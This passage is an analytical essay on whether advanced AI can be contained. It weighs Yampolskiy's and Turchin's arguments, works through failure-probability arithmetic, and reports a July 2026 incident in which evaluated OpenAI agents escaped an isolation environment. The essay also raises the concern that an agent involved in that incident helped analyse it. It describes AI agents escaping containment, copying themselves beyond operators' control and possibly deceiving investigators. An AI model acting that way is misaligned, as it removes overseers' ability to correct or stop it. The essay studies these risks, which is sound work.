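His case is stronger if the claim is about what will probably happen. The risk from ordinary software often falls as people find and fix its faults, but a container around an improving AI has to hold a more capable system every year. If the annual chance of failure starts at 0.1% and doubles each year, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is about 72%. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems they contain, and no theorem proves that they will or that they won't.

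The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong in one respect. Physics prevents a perpetual motion machine from working even briefly, but a container can work for a week, which may be long enough for a test. Yampolskiy accepts that people can keep up for a while and that isolation provides extra time.

### When one failure is final

Much of Yampolskiy's case rests on the claim that there will be no second chance. Someone whose bank account is hacked can get a new card and password, but a destroyed civilisation can't be replaced. He writes that where humanity's existence is at stake, there is "no such thing as partial safety". That is true of the outcome, since the disaster either happens or doesn't, but the choices people make beforehand can still make them more or less safe, and a 1% chance of disaster is far better than a 50% chance.

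In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down podcast guests' arguments into separate premises. They compared Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks fears like Yampolskiy's are overstated. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about questions such as how fast AI will advance and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures appearing along the way. For instance, he expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative messages, much as a spam filter does.

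Recovering from failures can reduce the risk of irreversible failure as much as preventing them does. The container with a 31% chance of failing within ten years has only about a 1.8% chance of failing irreversibly in that period if people notice and reverse 95% of failures in time. If they reverse half, the chance is about 17%.

A failure becomes irreversible when people don't notice it in time, can no longer act, or cannot undo the damage. The charity can ask for a wrongly paid deposit back, and it can apologise for an insulting email to its speakers, though it cannot unsend it. If the agent copied itself to computers that nobody at the charity controls, switching off the original would not stop the copies. Escape is the failure most likely to be final, because it can remove people's means of correcting it. For a superintelligence that had spread around the world, Yampolskiy's assumption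 of no second chance seems reasonable, and Vermeer at RAND found no reliable technical remedy. But the assumption is much too strong to apply to every fault in a container.

### The July 2026 incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation left an environment meant to isolate them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read only part of the evidence themselves. Because there was so much of it, they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), one of the agents used for the analysis had taken part in the incident, and the investigators don't think it deceived them but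 cannot confirm this.

The incident shows that isolation at a leading AI company can fail against systems short of superintelligence. A more capable agent with the same aims would presumably have escaped the same environment too. Turchin's hope of containing a human-level AI therefore depends on safeguards much better than those in use that month.

The number of agents also matters. Turchin designed his container for a single program on one computer, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its evaluation. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 86%. It would be higher if the agents helped each other.

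The incident is evidence that a particular arrangement was inadequate, but it reveals little about arrangements with more varied layers or fewer connections. One escape does not show that every container must fail, although Yampolskiy took it as confirmation of his 2012 prediction that AI would escape from any confinement. The agents also succeeded through abilities that people could understand afterwards, whereas many arguments about superintelligence assume abilities that people could not understand.

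People also survived this failure and could study it. In the Planned Obsolescence essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last. But warnings help only if people act on them. According to Axios, OpenAI has said that its teams saw signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May.

### Ban, limit or manage

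Yampolskiy concludes that nobody should ever build a general superintelligence. He told The Great Simplification that a pause would not be enough and called for a permanent ban, with the United States and China pressuring the leading companies. People would instead build narrow systems that do one job, such as predicting how proteins fold. The Future of Life Institute's public statement of October 2025 proposes a less restrictive prohibition, which would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely, along with strong public support. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

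A ban on building superintelligence avoids the problem of containing something smarter than its guards, and it makes most sense to people who think an escape would be both likely and irreversible. But the impossibility of guaranteeing containment isn't enough to justify a ban. That also requires judging that the remaining risk outweighs the benefits. A permanent ban would also have to hold forever. If there were a 1% chance each year that some group broke it and built a superintelligence, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 40%. Such a ban could still be well worth having, but anyone who accepts it despite that risk cannot reject containment merely for being imperfect.

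Turchin proposes limiting what AI systems can do and how often people use the strongest ones. This would keep some of the benefits, and it is consistent with the evidence that containment works better on weaker systems. He warned that a very well isolated AI might be good only for abstract mathematics. Even that could be useful, since people can verify a proof with a proof checker without trusting the system that wrote it.

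It is hard to know when to stop making an AI more capable, because nobody has measured the level at which it becomes too capable for its container. Turchin notes that narrow systems tend to become more general because generality makes them more effective. Companies also gain by building slightly more capable systems than their rivals. A ban faces the same difficulty, because it needs a legal definition of superintelligence that people can apply before anyone builds one.

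Other researchers propose managing the remaining risk. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both describe defence in depth as part of their approach. They recommend more research on techniques that fail for different reasons, and more caution in developing AI if existing techniques turn out to fail together. The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses tend to be expensive, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to use them than companies afraid of falling behind.

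Managing the risk lets people learn from mistakes, so it is the most attractive option while mistakes remain recoverable. It becomes a gamble once a single mistake might be impossible to recover from. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants a new science of training models that have no motive to cheat, as well as minimum standards for every developer. A company that adopted such standards alone would take on a burden that its competitors did not.
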